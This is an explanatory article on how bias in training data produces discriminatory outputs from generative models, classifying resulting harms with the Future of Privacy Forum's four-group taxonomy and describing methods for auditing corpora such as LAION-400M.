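# Bias in Training Data and Discriminatory Outputs of Generative Models: Loss of Opportunity, Economic Loss, Social Harm and Loss of Freedom

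## How a generative model learns from data, and what counts as discrimination

Generative models are computer systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and image generators such as Midjourney run on them. The models learn to do this from a training corpus, a very large collection of text, images or both, much of which comes from the web. Such a collection misrepresents the real population, because some groups rarely appear in it and others appear mostly in stereotyped roles. A model trained on it can reproduce both patterns in its text, images or recommendations, and people can lose work, money, social standing or even their freedom as a result.

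*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), an early systematic account of the problem in large language models from the AI laboratory DeepMind, sorts 21 risks into six areas and lists discrimination, exclusion and toxic language first. Its explanation of the cause is still the usual starting point. Language models are trained to reproduce human language as accurately as possible, so they also reproduce the prejudice in it. A model can therefore score very well on the measure used to train it and still produce discriminatory text.

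### Learning from sentences and from captioned pictures

The basic task of a language model is to predict the next word. Take the opening "On a typical day, the carpenter sharpens", and suppose that a corpus contains 100 passages like it. The next word is "his" in 80 of them, "her" in 15 and "their" in 5. During training the model gives a probability to every word that could follow. The software looks up the word that does follow, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so as to make that word more probable next time. The penalty for each passage is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true word. Over the 100 passages the average penalty is

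−(0.80 log p(his) + 0.15 log p(her) + 0.05 log p(their)),

which is smallest when the three probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. With natural logarithms the minimum is about 0.61. A model that gave the three words equal chances would pay 1.10. Nothing in this arithmetic separates a rule of grammar from a prejudice about carpenters, since both are regularities that lower the penalty.

No real corpus contains that sentence a hundred times. The model uses the same weights for every sentence, so passages about joiners, workshops and men called Dave also affect its prediction.

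The system writes by drawing a word according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. "His" would then follow in about 80 of 100 attempts. Software that always chooses the most likely word would print "his" every time, so an 80 per cent skew in the data would become 100 per cent in the output. A skew that is larger in the output than in the data is called bias amplification.

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) gave openings of this kind ("On a typical day, the [occupation] ...") to OLMo 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training corpus outsiders can search. Across 220 occupations, women appeared somewhat less often in the model's output than in the corpus. The researchers tried four methods of choosing each word, none as extreme as always choosing the most likely one. The method and the type of prompt explained less than 3 per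 cent of the variation in how often women appeared, so in this case the settings did not cause most of the skew.

An image generator learns from pictures with captions. In the common diffusion design, the software adds a known amount of random noise to a picture and trains a network to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. After many repetitions, the network learns what pictures with a given caption tend to look like. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise over dozens of steps, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. If most training pictures captioned "a doctor" show men, the system will generate a man more often than a woman for that prompt. According to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation*, the company trained its models on "the joint distribution of online images and text" and then applied heavy post-training.

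### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict or reconstruct its corpus, as in the carpenter example. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of instructions with good answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Reinforcement learning then rewards desirable outputs, such as correct solutions to mathematical problems.

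OLMo 3, a later model family from the same institute, used far more data in pretraining than in post-training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Post-training used 45 billion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), or less than a hundredth as many. For the largest model, base training took about 47 days and post-training about 9.

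The second stage is small, but it changes what users see. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked four successive versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for short life stories of workers in 15 occupations, without stating the worker's gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If the base model wrote about women and men equally often in some occupation, the final version would write about women in roughly 76 of 100 stories. Occupation mattered far more. The odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. Post-training made female characters more likely overall but left the base model's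 occupational stereotypes in place. Thaler's group had found much the same in the older OLMo, where the post-trained version wrote about women more often in most occupations but least so in traditionally male ones. Both studies tested fairly small models from one developer, and commercial assistants may differ.

Post-training also adds new data, produced by different people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that preference judgements often come from very few people. Peking University hired 28 annotators for one widely known dataset. In a volunteer project with more than 13,000 contributors, 89.1 per cent of the annotators identified as male. A model trained on such judgements learns the annotators' ideas of what makes an answer polite, professional or risky.

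### Scarcity and stereotype

"Biased data" covers two faults that need different remedies. The first is scarcity, measured by the representativeness gap, which is the difference between a group's share of the corpus and its share of the population the model is meant to serve. The second is stereotyped association, in which a group appears with a trait, role or topic more often than expected by chance. Either fault can occur without the other. For example, if half the pictures in a collection show women, but mainly in kitchens, women are not scarce but are strongly associated with kitchens.

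The two can also reinforce each other. Weidinger and colleagues distinguish text written by a group from text about it, and a group whose members wrote little of the data may still be mentioned in it often. Developers' filters for low-quality pages can make this imbalance worse. Ziems and colleagues report that these filters shift the data away from what members of a group write and towards what outsiders write about them.

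Adding more data of the same kind fixes neither fault. If 20 of 1,000 wedding pictures come from India, where more than a sixth of the world's people live, a collection ten times as large from the same websites will have 200 Indian weddings among 10,000 pictures, which is still 2 per cent. The model will draw Indian weddings better because it has more examples to learn from, but it will not draw one more often when asked for "a wedding". If the carpenter example had 1,000 passages instead of 100, "his" would follow in 800 of them. The same probabilities would still give the lowest penalty, and the extra data would only make the model's estimates of them more certain.

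Collecting more data only on the neglected group can help when the training data has too few examples of that group, but not when the examples carry biased labels. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates the difference with two hypothetical engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles. She adds pictures of women until the sexes are equally represented, and the detector improves. The other trains a program to predict job candidates' suitability from ratings that people gave in the past. The program rates few women as suitable, so he also collects many more examples of women, but the results don't change because the raters had marked women down and every new example carries the same kind of rating.

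Two further points come from the same work. First, neither equal nor proportional shares of the data are always enough. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the population may get a less reliable model even from a perfectly representative sample, because the sample contains few examples of that group. Second, a stereotype need not rest on an error. In 2018 women led 5 per cent of the 500 largest US companies on *Fortune* magazine's list, so a set of pictures of chief executives with 5 per cent women would have been accurate. Whether an image search should show that proportion is a question of values that counting the data cannot settle.

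### Three forms of discriminatory output

Faults in the training data matter when they affect the model's output, which can discriminate in three ways. Researchers call these representational, quality-of-service and allocational harms.

The most visible kind is demeaning or stereotyped content. Weidinger's group cited a test of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in which the model matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23 per cent of cases. A single output like that is offensive, but other stereotypes become visible only across many outputs. For example, one adventure story with a male villain is unremarkable, but a model that never writes a female villain has a pattern. This kind also includes omissions, as when a chatbot defines a family as a married man and woman with children.

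A model can serve some groups worse without insulting anyone, so *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) treats this problem separately from stereotypes. Weidinger's group gave the invented example of a chatbot that is asked whether dolphins are fish or mammals. It explains the difference when asked in English, but says it does not know when asked in Czech. Models have improved greatly since 2021, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, still lists weaker performance in languages that are rarer in the training data. Speakers of non-standard dialects face the same problem within one language. Developers may not notice, because people who get poor answers often switch to the standard form instead of complaining.

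The third form is an unequal decision, which arises when someone uses a model to select or score people for a job, a flat, a loan or a university place. The other two forms can lead to it. Ziems and colleagues mention automated exam marking that works less well for students whose backgrounds are missing from the training data. In this case, the poorer service is itself the unfair decision.

### Treatment, impact and proxies

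A biased output is not always unlawful discrimination. Anti-discrimination law protects a list of characteristics, such as race, sex, religion, age and disability, that varies by country. Social class and education are usually not on the list, so someone who gets worse results from a model because they write in a working-class style may have no legal claim.

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a lender charges a woman more than a man with the same finances because she is a woman. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. For example, an employer's rule of rejecting everyone with a two-year career gap applies to both sexes, but it will exclude more women because more women stop work to raise children. Such a rule can be lawful if the employer shows a good enough reason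 for it. British law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

A proxy is a neutral-looking feature that carries information about a protected characteristic. Postcodes can reveal race where neighbourhoods are segregated. Dialect can also reveal race, and Ziems and colleagues cite research in which language models were more likely to suggest less prestigious jobs for speakers of marginalised dialects. Because of proxies, deleting names and the "sex" field from an application does not remove all the information it carries about protected characteristics.

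Weidinger and colleagues retell the case of an experimental Amazon recruiting tool that ranked applicants by their CVs and marked down those containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Engineers corrected for such terms, but the tool still disfavoured women because its training data reflected the company's past hiring, which had favoured men. Amazon had too few examples of successful female applicants to retrain the tool, and it abandoned the project.

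### Generative models and scoring systems

Amazon's tool was a predictive scoring system rather than a generative model, and many of the best-known cases of algorithmic discrimination did not involve generative models either. To build a scoring system, a developer collects past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, and fits a model that assigns each new case a number or a category. The number might be the estimated chance of default or of a new arrest. An auditor can later compare the scores with what happened for each group, but a generated story about a carpenter has no such outcome to compare it with.

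In 2021, Weidinger's group warned that language models could deny people jobs and credit. The cases they cited were mostly systems that scored creditworthiness, risk of reoffending or job suitability. They expected the same unfairness to recur in products built on language models unless developers acted. That was a reasonable forecast, but evidence about scoring systems does not prove that language models cause the same harm.

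The two kinds overlap when someone uses a generative model to do a scoring system's work. Suppose a recruiter pastes 50 résumés into a chatbot and asks for the best five. The answer is ordinary text, but like a score, it eliminates the other 45 applicants. The chatbot ranks them using whatever associations between names, schools, hobbies and competence it learned in pretraining, as altered by post-training, rather than patterns learned from this employer's past hires. Similarly, a bank clerk might ask for a draft assessment of a loan applicant. The clerk still makes the decision, but the draft already uses one description, such as "limited credit history", where another, such as "no record of missed payments", might fit the same person.

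The cause is harder to find in the second situation than in Amazon's. Amazon could examine its own hiring records, but the employer with the chatbot would have to examine a corpus of trillions of tokens that belongs to someone else, and few developers of leading models disclose in any detail what their training data contains.

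## Sorting harms into four types

Someone may miss out on a job because a recruiter asked a chatbot for the best five of 50 applicants, or be refused a loan because a clerk adopted a chatbot's wording. An investigator has to establish what kind of loss each person suffered, because that largely determines which law applies and what evidence is needed to prove the case. A common vocabulary for these losses comes from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit in Washington, DC, that works on data protection and new technology.

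The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) drew up its classification in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was planning a workshop on "informational injury", roughly the harm people suffer through the use of data about them. In FPF's *Comments in Advance of December 12, 2017 Informational Injury Workshop P175413* (2017), Lauren Smith and Stacey Gray wrote that existing analyses "often fail to separate harms from causes and solutions". FPF had reviewed 34 books, articles and reports, including two White House reports on big data and the news organisation ProPublica's series on biased software. Most of the 34 concerned scoring, hiring, online prices, advertising or search. FPF collected the harms these writers described and sorted them by what the injured person or group loses. The resulting catalogue lists harms that experts had proposed,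 whether or not anyone had measured them.

The October letter named the four groups loss of opportunity, economic loss, social stigmatization and loss of liberty. When the Future of Privacy Forum published its chart that December, with *Unfairness By Algorithm* as the introduction, it renamed the third group "social detriment".

### The four groups and two further divisions

The current definitions come from *Potential Harms and Mitigation Practices for Automated Decision-making and Generative AI* (Ezzell, 2025), FPF's update of the chart. Loss of opportunity covers harms in areas such as the workplace, housing, social support, healthcare and education. Economic loss covers harms that mainly cause financial injury or discrimination in the market for goods and services. Social detriment, or social harm, affects a person's sense of self, self-worth, well-being or standing in the community.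 Loss of freedom, now officially called "loss of liberty or life", covers anything that constrains physical freedom or autonomy or threatens human life.

FPF then divides each group twice. An individual harm falls on a particular person, such as a rejected job candidate, while a collective harm falls chiefly on a group or on society, such as unequal access to jobs. Individual harms are in turn either illegal, generally under civil rights law, or merely unfair, meaning that they are usually legal but many people would object to them. Ezzell's examples include these:

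| Group | Individual, illegal | Individual, unfair | Collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of opportunity | A hiring tool excludes candidates by year of birth | A filter on distance from work excludes people of colour | Groups have unequal access to jobs |
| Economic loss | A lender refuses everyone in certain neighbourhoods ("redlining") | A company does not show some credit offers to certain groups | Groups have unequal access to credit |
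| Social detriment | No example | Surveys in early schooling narrow a person's idea of possible careers | An image generator shows only men for "CEO" and only women for "teacher" |
| Loss of liberty or life | Medical advice rests solely on race, colour, national origin or insurance status | Software detects skin cancer less accurately on darker skin | "Predictive policing" sends more police to minority neighbourhoods |

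The empty cell reflects a gap in the law. Gizmodo's *Why the Law Doesn’t (and Sometimes Shouldn’t) Protect Us From the Algorithms*, a news report on the 2017 chart, contrasted a bank whose software refuses every loan application from Black women with a filter bubble, in which a social media feed shows people only views they already hold. The bank breaks an existing law, but no law covers filter bubbles. Smith doubted that a law should. She asked whether a platform ought to work out each user's politics and ensure that 30 per cent of their news came from another side, and she was not sure that users would want that.

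FPF separated unfair practices that resemble illegal ones from those with no illegal counterpart, because it expected different remedies to work for each. Hiding a credit offer, for example, resembles refusing credit.

The line between illegal and unfair is less firm in practice than in the table. Ezzell lists the commuting filter as unfair, but it is a case of disparate impact, so an employer who could not justify it might well lose in court. She acknowledges that the classification varies with the legal regime. An investigator can use the columns for a first guess, but whether a practice is illegal depends on the country, the sector and the employer's reasons.

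### What changed in 2025

Ezzell's update kept the four groups but widened the last, loss of liberty. In 2017 that group covered surveillance, suspicion and incarceration. The update adds healthcare discrimination and risks to physical safety. Its examples include a detection system that misses pedestrians because of their skin colour.

The addition created an inconsistency, because Ezzell's definition of loss of opportunity includes healthcare but her table places healthcare discrimination under loss of liberty or life. An auditor following the definition and another following the table could therefore put the same faulty skin-cancer detector in different groups, and their totals would not match. They could avoid this by classifying each case by what the patient lost, so that a refused appointment counts as loss of opportunity and a missed tumour as loss of liberty or life.

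The "CEO" example also changed. In the 2017 chart an image search returned only pictures of men, and in the 2025 table a generative tool produces them. An engineer would look for the fault in a different place in each system, because a search engine only selects existing photographs. FPF could swap one system for the other because the viewer sees the same thing. Ezzell lists these pictures under "confirmation bias", and her example of "stereotype reinforcement" is people's assumption that computed decisions are less biased than human ones. The two examples would fit better if they were swapped.

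A separate table, new in 2025, covers heightened risks of generative AI under six headings: fraud and scams, privacy and security, intellectual property, misinformation, accuracy, and safety. Bias in training data appears only once, last in a list of accuracy problems that begins with hallucination (invented facts). It fits poorly under accuracy, because a generator can match the real share of women among chief executives and still repeat a stereotype. Ezzell also writes that generative AI can worsen existing risks when people use it in automated decisions, such as to summarise patient records or write police reports. The older table of harms is therefore still the one to consult for discrimination, even when the system is a chatbot.

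### Other ways of sorting the same harms

Several organisations use similar lists, some of which are not independent of FPF's. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, testified to a US House of Representatives committee in June 2019. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (Buolamwini, 2019) includes a table that sorts harms into three groups: loss of opportunity, economic loss and social stigmatization. The table puts loss of liberty and increased surveillance under social stigmatization, along with stereotypes and injuries to dignity.

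The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, later adopted this version for its report *Generative AI's Impact & Paths Forward*. In it, Fergusson, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2023) call the version Buolamwini's taxonomy and cite her research on face analysis. But her own footnote refers readers to FPF's 2017 publication for the "full chart", and FPF lists the EPIC report among the literature for its 2025 update. The similarity between the three lists is therefore weak evidence that they divide the subject correctly.

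Buolamwini's shorter version has only three groups, so a tally based on it puts a month in jail in the same group as an insulting picture. There is some reason to call an arrest stigmatizing, since it damages a person's standing, but the tally loses the difference between the two harms. Fergusson and colleagues partly make up for this by also using a list from the law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove. That list has seven types of harm, including physical harm and discrimination. FPF has no separate type for discrimination because discrimination can cause a loss in any of its four groups.

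Microsoft describes "harms modeling" as an informal framework that product teams use to anticipate damage before release. Its *Types of harm* includes opportunity loss, economic loss, liberty loss and social detriment, along with physical injury, loss of privacy and environmental damage. Microsoft puts filter bubbles under opportunity loss because they reduce the choices and information available to a person, while FPF puts them under social detriment as a collective harm. Both choices are defensible, but a company using Microsoft's list and a regulator using FPF's would report different numbers in these two categories for the same news feed.

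Academic researchers more often start from the three forms of discriminatory output: representational, quality-of-service and allocational harm. In *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 works, mostly from computing research, and grouped the harms under five themes: these three forms, harm to relations between people, and harm to society at large. In their definitions, a representational harm must reinforce the subordination of a social group, and an allocative harm (their term for allocational harm) must fall on a historically marginalised group in an area that affects its material well-being. FPF's first two groups, loss of opportunity and economic loss, are subtypes of allocative harm in this scheme.

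The schemes place some familiar cases as follows:

| Case | FPF | Buolamwini | Microsoft | Shelby and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring | Opportunity | Opportunity | Opportunity | Allocative: economic loss in their table, opportunity loss in their text |
| Biased insurance | Opportunity | Opportunity | Opportunity | Allocative: economic loss |
| Only men shown for "CEO" | Social detriment | Social stigmatization | Social detriment | Representational |
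| Filter bubbles | Social detriment | Not listed | Opportunity | Societal: information harm |
| Biased policing | Liberty or life | Social stigmatization | Liberty | Societal: political and civic harm |

FPF's scheme has no obvious place for a service that works worse for some people but has not yet deprived them of a job, a loan or pay. Shelby and colleagues cite research on speech recognition in which the software got 35 per cent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. People in the first group have to repeat themselves or change how they talk. Buolamwini calls this extra work the "exclusion overhead". One of her examples is a transgender former Uber driver who reported more than 100 requests to verify the account over 18 months. The driver had to pull over for each photo, and Uber suspended the account because the photos did not match. Neither system was generative,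 but a chatbot that misreads a dialect creates the same kind of extra work.

In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier lists partly for disagreements like these, because the lists' terms "mean different things to different people". Their own list draws on a public record of more than 1,500 incidents and has nine main types with 69 subtypes. That is hard to memorise, but their testing method is useful for shorter lists too. Volunteers classified incidents separately, compared their answers, and reworded the definitions wherever they had disagreed. An audit team could try this with 20 of its own cases before it starts counting.

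### Classifying a case: a chatbot that screens tenants

Suppose a letting agent has 40 applications for one flat. She pastes them into a chatbot and asks for a one-line assessment of each applicant and a shortlist of six. Two applicants earn the same, have never missed a payment and have spent the past year living with relatives. The chatbot writes "saved money by living with family, reliable" for Daniel Clarke and "no stable address, relatives may move in" for Amina Yusuf. It shortlists Clarke but not Yusuf.

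Yusuf has lost the chance of a flat, which is an individual loss of opportunity. Its legal status depends on why the chatbot marked her down, which the investigator does not know yet. If the chatbot would have praised the same application under the name Clarke, she may have a claim for disparate treatment. The obvious first check is to run the application again with the names exchanged. If the chatbot marks down everyone who has no tenancy of their own, the rule is neutral on its face. It could still be unlawful disparate impact if it excludes recent migrants much more often than other people and the agent has no good reason for it.

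Other harms may follow from the same line of text. If Yusuf ends up paying £60 a month more for a similar flat elsewhere, she also suffers an economic loss. The remark about relatives is a social harm, because nothing in her application supports it. Even if she never reads it and so never feels insulted, a year of such remarks could strengthen the agent's prejudice about families like hers. There may also be a collective harm. If most agents in a city use the same chatbot, applicants like Yusuf could be refused by every agent they try, although each agent has turned down only a few of them.

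This case does not include loss of freedom. It would if the chatbot had suggested that her documents were forged and the agent had called the police, who then detained her. An investigator who feels obliged to find harms in all four groups will end up inventing some.

Shelby's group would call the remark a representational harm and the lost place on the shortlist an allocative one. The agent rejects Yusuf because of the remark, so the first harm leads directly to the second.

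Overlaps of this kind make totals misleading. Suppose ten applicants lose a flat, all ten receive a stereotyped assessment, and four of them later pay higher rent. The record has 24 entries for only ten victims, so an audit should give both figures.

### Severity and cause

FPF does not rank the harms, so a discount that someone never saw and a prison sentence each take up one cell. Microsoft asks product teams to rate each harm by severity, scale (how many people it could affect), probability and frequency. In the letting example, a stereotyped remark would score low on severity and high on frequency, while a wrongful detention would score the reverse. Microsoft does not say how to weigh the four ratings, so two teams with the same facts could still disagree about which problem to fix first.

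Classifying a harm also does not show how it compares with what a human decision-maker would have caused. Ezzell notes that a harm from automation may or may not be worse. The letting agent might have rejected Yusuf without the chatbot. To find out whether the chatbot made matters worse, the investigator would have to compare its shortlists with those the agent drew up before she used it.

The scheme also doesn't identify causes, since FPF set out to keep harms and their causes separate. The chatbot may have learned from web pages that link names like Yusuf's with crowded homes. The people who judged its answers in post-training may have preferred cautious assessments of unfamiliar applicants. The agent may have typed that the landlord wanted "settled" tenants, or the software may have misread a scanned form. Yusuf's lost flat belongs in the same cell under all four explanations, but only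 the first concerns the pretraining data, and testing it requires evidence about what the corpus contains.

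## Checking a training corpus for gaps and stereotypes

To find out whether a chatbot's training corpus links names like Amina Yusuf's with crowded homes, an investigator can audit the corpus by counting how often such names appear and which words appear with them. The auditor chooses a population to compare the corpus with, labels the people who appear in the data, calculates each group's share, measures which words and topics appear with each group, and checks what the developer's filters removed before training.

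Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, took most of these steps on a large scale. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million web pictures, each paired with its alt text, the short caption a web page stores for a picture. Its larger successor, LAION-5B, supplied training data for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION publishes links to the pictures rather than the pictures themselves, and some links have died. The researchers' copy, from September 2022, held 375.7 million pairs, about 91 per cent of the original.

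### Choosing the reference population

A share of 42 per cent men means little without an expected share to compare it with. The letting agent's chatbot assesses applicants for flats in one city, so local applicants are the right comparison. A general-purpose model has no single correct comparison, because almost anyone with an internet connection can use it. An auditor could use the world's population, the adults of one country or the model's actual users, and the same corpus may match one of these populations well and another badly. Choosing the population before counting is safer, because an auditor who has seen the counts may be tempted to pick the one that gives the more convenient result.

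Audits of text often compare languages instead of people, which can mislead. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test for language models, puts Tagalog at 0.010 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers start from. Khmer, the language of Cambodia, has 0.009 per cent, although the Philippines has several times as many people as Cambodia. Tagalog's share is so low because the Philippine internet is mostly in English. Counting by language therefore makes Filipinos look almost absent from the archive, though many may be there in English.

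### Labelling who appears

Few web pictures come with a statement of who is in them, so Girrbach's group used software to label them. A detection program, YOLO11, drew a box around each person it found. The researchers accepted fairly uncertain detections to miss as few people as possible, which gave 276.8 million boxes. They then dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels don't reliably match human ones below that size. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures. One person checked 200 pictures by hand and found 82.5 per cent correct. Another 10 per cent had a box around something that was not human, and in 7.5 per cent the program had missed somebody.

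For gender, three AI models that can read pictures each labelled 3 million of the boxes as "female", "male", "mixed" (several people in one box) or "unclear". The researchers selected 100,000 boxes on which all three models agreed, though for "mixed" they sometimes accepted agreement between only two. They used most of these boxes to train a smaller classifier, which then labelled all 200 million. For race and ethnicity, they used seven categories and "unclear". They searched the captions for countries and other terms connected with each category, had the same three models label 7 million of the resulting pictures, and trained a second classifier on examples where all three agreed.

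The gender classifier was right on 97.2 per cent of pictures held back from training, and the race classifier on 87.4 per cent. These figures overstate the accuracy of both, because the researchers had already removed nearly all the pictures on which the three models disagreed. The gender classifier scored 95 and 90 per cent on two outside collections.

Comparison with people is a harder test. Two annotators labelled 648 pictures, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that luck alone would produce:

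κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pictures on which the labels match, and p_e is the share expected to match by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On race, kappa was 0.654 between the two people and averaged 0.638 between the classifier and each person. If all eight labels were equally common, chance would produce 12.5 per cent agreement, and a kappa of 0.654 would mean that two people chose the same label for about 70 per cent of the pictures, not 65.4 per cent.

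The classifier therefore agrees with people nearly as well as they agree with each other. Better software would not help much, since people disagree too. Disagreement was high among the labels White, Latino and Middle Eastern, and between East Asian and Southeast Asian. The labels record how a person looks to an observer, and Girrbach's group warns against reading them as anyone's actual identity.

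Such errors distort small groups most. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 people, 280 are White and 20 are Middle Eastern. If a classifier wrongly labels 5 per cent of the White people as Middle Eastern, it adds 14 people to the at most 20 it labels correctly, so at least two fifths of the people labelled Middle Eastern are mislabelled.

Labels for text can be wrong too. Common Crawl identifies languages with CLD2, a program that recognises 160 of them. The published language shares count only the main language of each page, so they leave out any others on it. *M-GATE* adds that CLD2 probably undercounts Arabic substantially, because of its many dialects and the way the program handles its script.

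### Counting shares

In LAION-400M, about 42 per cent of the boxes show men, 35 per cent show women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Excluding the mixed and unclear boxes, women make up about 45 per cent, a representativeness gap of four or five percentage points if the reference is the world's population. Girrbach and colleagues say that this imbalance explains why CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, treats men as the default. The imbalance may well contribute, but a count of the data cannot establish a cause.

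About 28 per cent of the boxes show White people, roughly four times as many as show Black people, the next largest group. More than half of all boxes are labelled "unclear" for race. If the auditor leaves those out, the White share rises to more than 55 per cent. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one, without its denominator, will get the wrong idea of the collection.

For text, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, compared each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of the world's speakers. The last two columns follow from their figures:

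| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Gap in points | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | +23.6 | 2.3 times |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | −8.7 | 0.39 times |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | −3.4 | 0.17 times |

Chinese has the larger gap in points, but Arabic is scarcer relative to its number of speakers, so an audit should give both measures.

A language's measured share of a corpus also depends on the unit counted. In the July 2026 crawl, English had 40.6 per cent of pages, Turkish 1.35, Persian 0.70 and Arabic 0.65, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). In a survey from the same month that counted websites instead of pages, English had 49.6 per cent. Neither source counted tokens, and a language with long pages may have a larger share of tokens than of pages.

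Language shares differ again in developers' filtered corpora. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, lists the make-up of FineWeb-2, a multilingual web corpus that leaves out English. Russian has 13.3 per cent of the documents, Mandarin 12.7 and Standard Arabic 1.3. Arabic's share is about twice what it is in Common Crawl, mostly because FineWeb-2 has no English. Removing English from the July crawl would by itself raise Arabic from 0.65 to 1.1 per cent.

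Regional shares are even rougher. Common Crawl assigns web addresses to continents by their endings, such as .de or .br. Its 2026 figures are 29.7 per cent for Europe, 8.9 for Asia, 3.0 for South America and 0.6 for Africa. Another 45 per cent of the crawl is on .com and .net addresses, which don't indicate a continent. North America gets only 1.6 per cent, obviously because so many American sites end in .com. Some African sites do too, so Africa's real share must be higher than 0.6 per cent. But about four in ten of the .com and .net pages would have to be African for Africa's share of the crawl to match its share of the world's population, which is nearly a fifth.

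Even an accurate figure for a language's share of a corpus does not show who wrote the pages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 and 8.3 per cent of the Turkmen pages to state media. For Chinese the figure is only 0.2 per cent, because the rest of the Chinese web is so large. A developer who closed the gap for Uyghur with more pages from the same outlets would also make the governments of Uyghur speakers more prominent in the corpus.

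### Measuring associations

Counts of single groups cannot reveal a stereotyped association. The usual measure for that is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)), where P(x) is the share of captions with the word, P(y) is the share with the group, and P(x, y) is the share with both. Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 captions, of which 10,000 contain "nurse" and 400,000 belong to pictures of women. If the two were unrelated, 40 per cent of the nurse captions, or 4,000, would belong to pictures of women. The auditor finds 8,000, so the ratio is 0.008 / (0.01 × 0.4) = 2, which means the pair occurs twice as often as expected by chance. With logarithms to base 2, the PMI is 1. A PMI of zero means no association, and a negative PMI means the pair is rarer than expected by chance.

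The same score can come from very little data. If "falconer" appears in five captions of this collection, four of them with women, its PMI is also 1. Auditors therefore set a minimum count. Girrbach's group set it at 100 appearances when comparing associations in the data with those in trained models.

PMI also makes small groups stand out. In this example, women appear in 40 per cent of the pictures, so the ratio for a word that appears only with women is 1 / 0.4 = 2.5, the highest possible. For a group that appears in 1 per cent of the pictures, the limit is 100. For this reason alone, a list of the strongest associations in a corpus will tend to fill up with rare groups.

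For crime, the researchers collected every LAION-400M picture whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words. They set aside pictures with unclear or mixed identities and compared each group's share with its share in the whole dataset. The change they report is the PMI ratio minus one, so it converts directly:

| Group | Change in share | Ratio to chance | PMI (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | +57% | 1.57 | 0.65 |
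| Middle Eastern | +206% | 3.06 | 1.61 |
| Black | +51% | 1.51 | 0.59 |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| Latino | +19% | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| South Asian | +13% | 1.13 | 0.18 |
| East Asian | −22% | 0.78 | −0.36 |
| White | −22% | 0.78 | −0.36 |

Both shares in such a comparison must leave out the same pictures. In the box counts, for example, white people are about 56 per cent of the labelled boxes, and a fall of 22 per cent would bring them to 44 per cent. An auditor who compared that figure with white people's 28 per cent share of all boxes would wrongly report a large rise.

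People disagree about race labels so often that the differences between the three groups with rises of 13 to 20 per cent are too small to interpret. The threefold figure for Middle Eastern people is harder to dismiss, because random mislabelling mixes groups together and usually makes them look more alike. A systematic error could still inflate it. The race classifier was trained on pictures whose captions named particular countries, and if many of the Middle Eastern examples were news photographs of wars, it may have learned to associate uniforms and rubble with ethnicity. A crime word in a caption also doesn't mean that the person in the picture is a criminal. Alt text describes the whole picture, so the person could be a victim, a police officer or an actor in a crime series. The count does establish that captions about crime go with some groups much more than with others.

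Girrbach's group scored the tone of the captions with VADER, a program that rates words as positive or negative. Of the captions that were not neutral, 33 per cent of those for men were negative, compared with 21 per cent for women. Among racial groups, the negative share was highest for Middle Eastern people, at 40 per cent.

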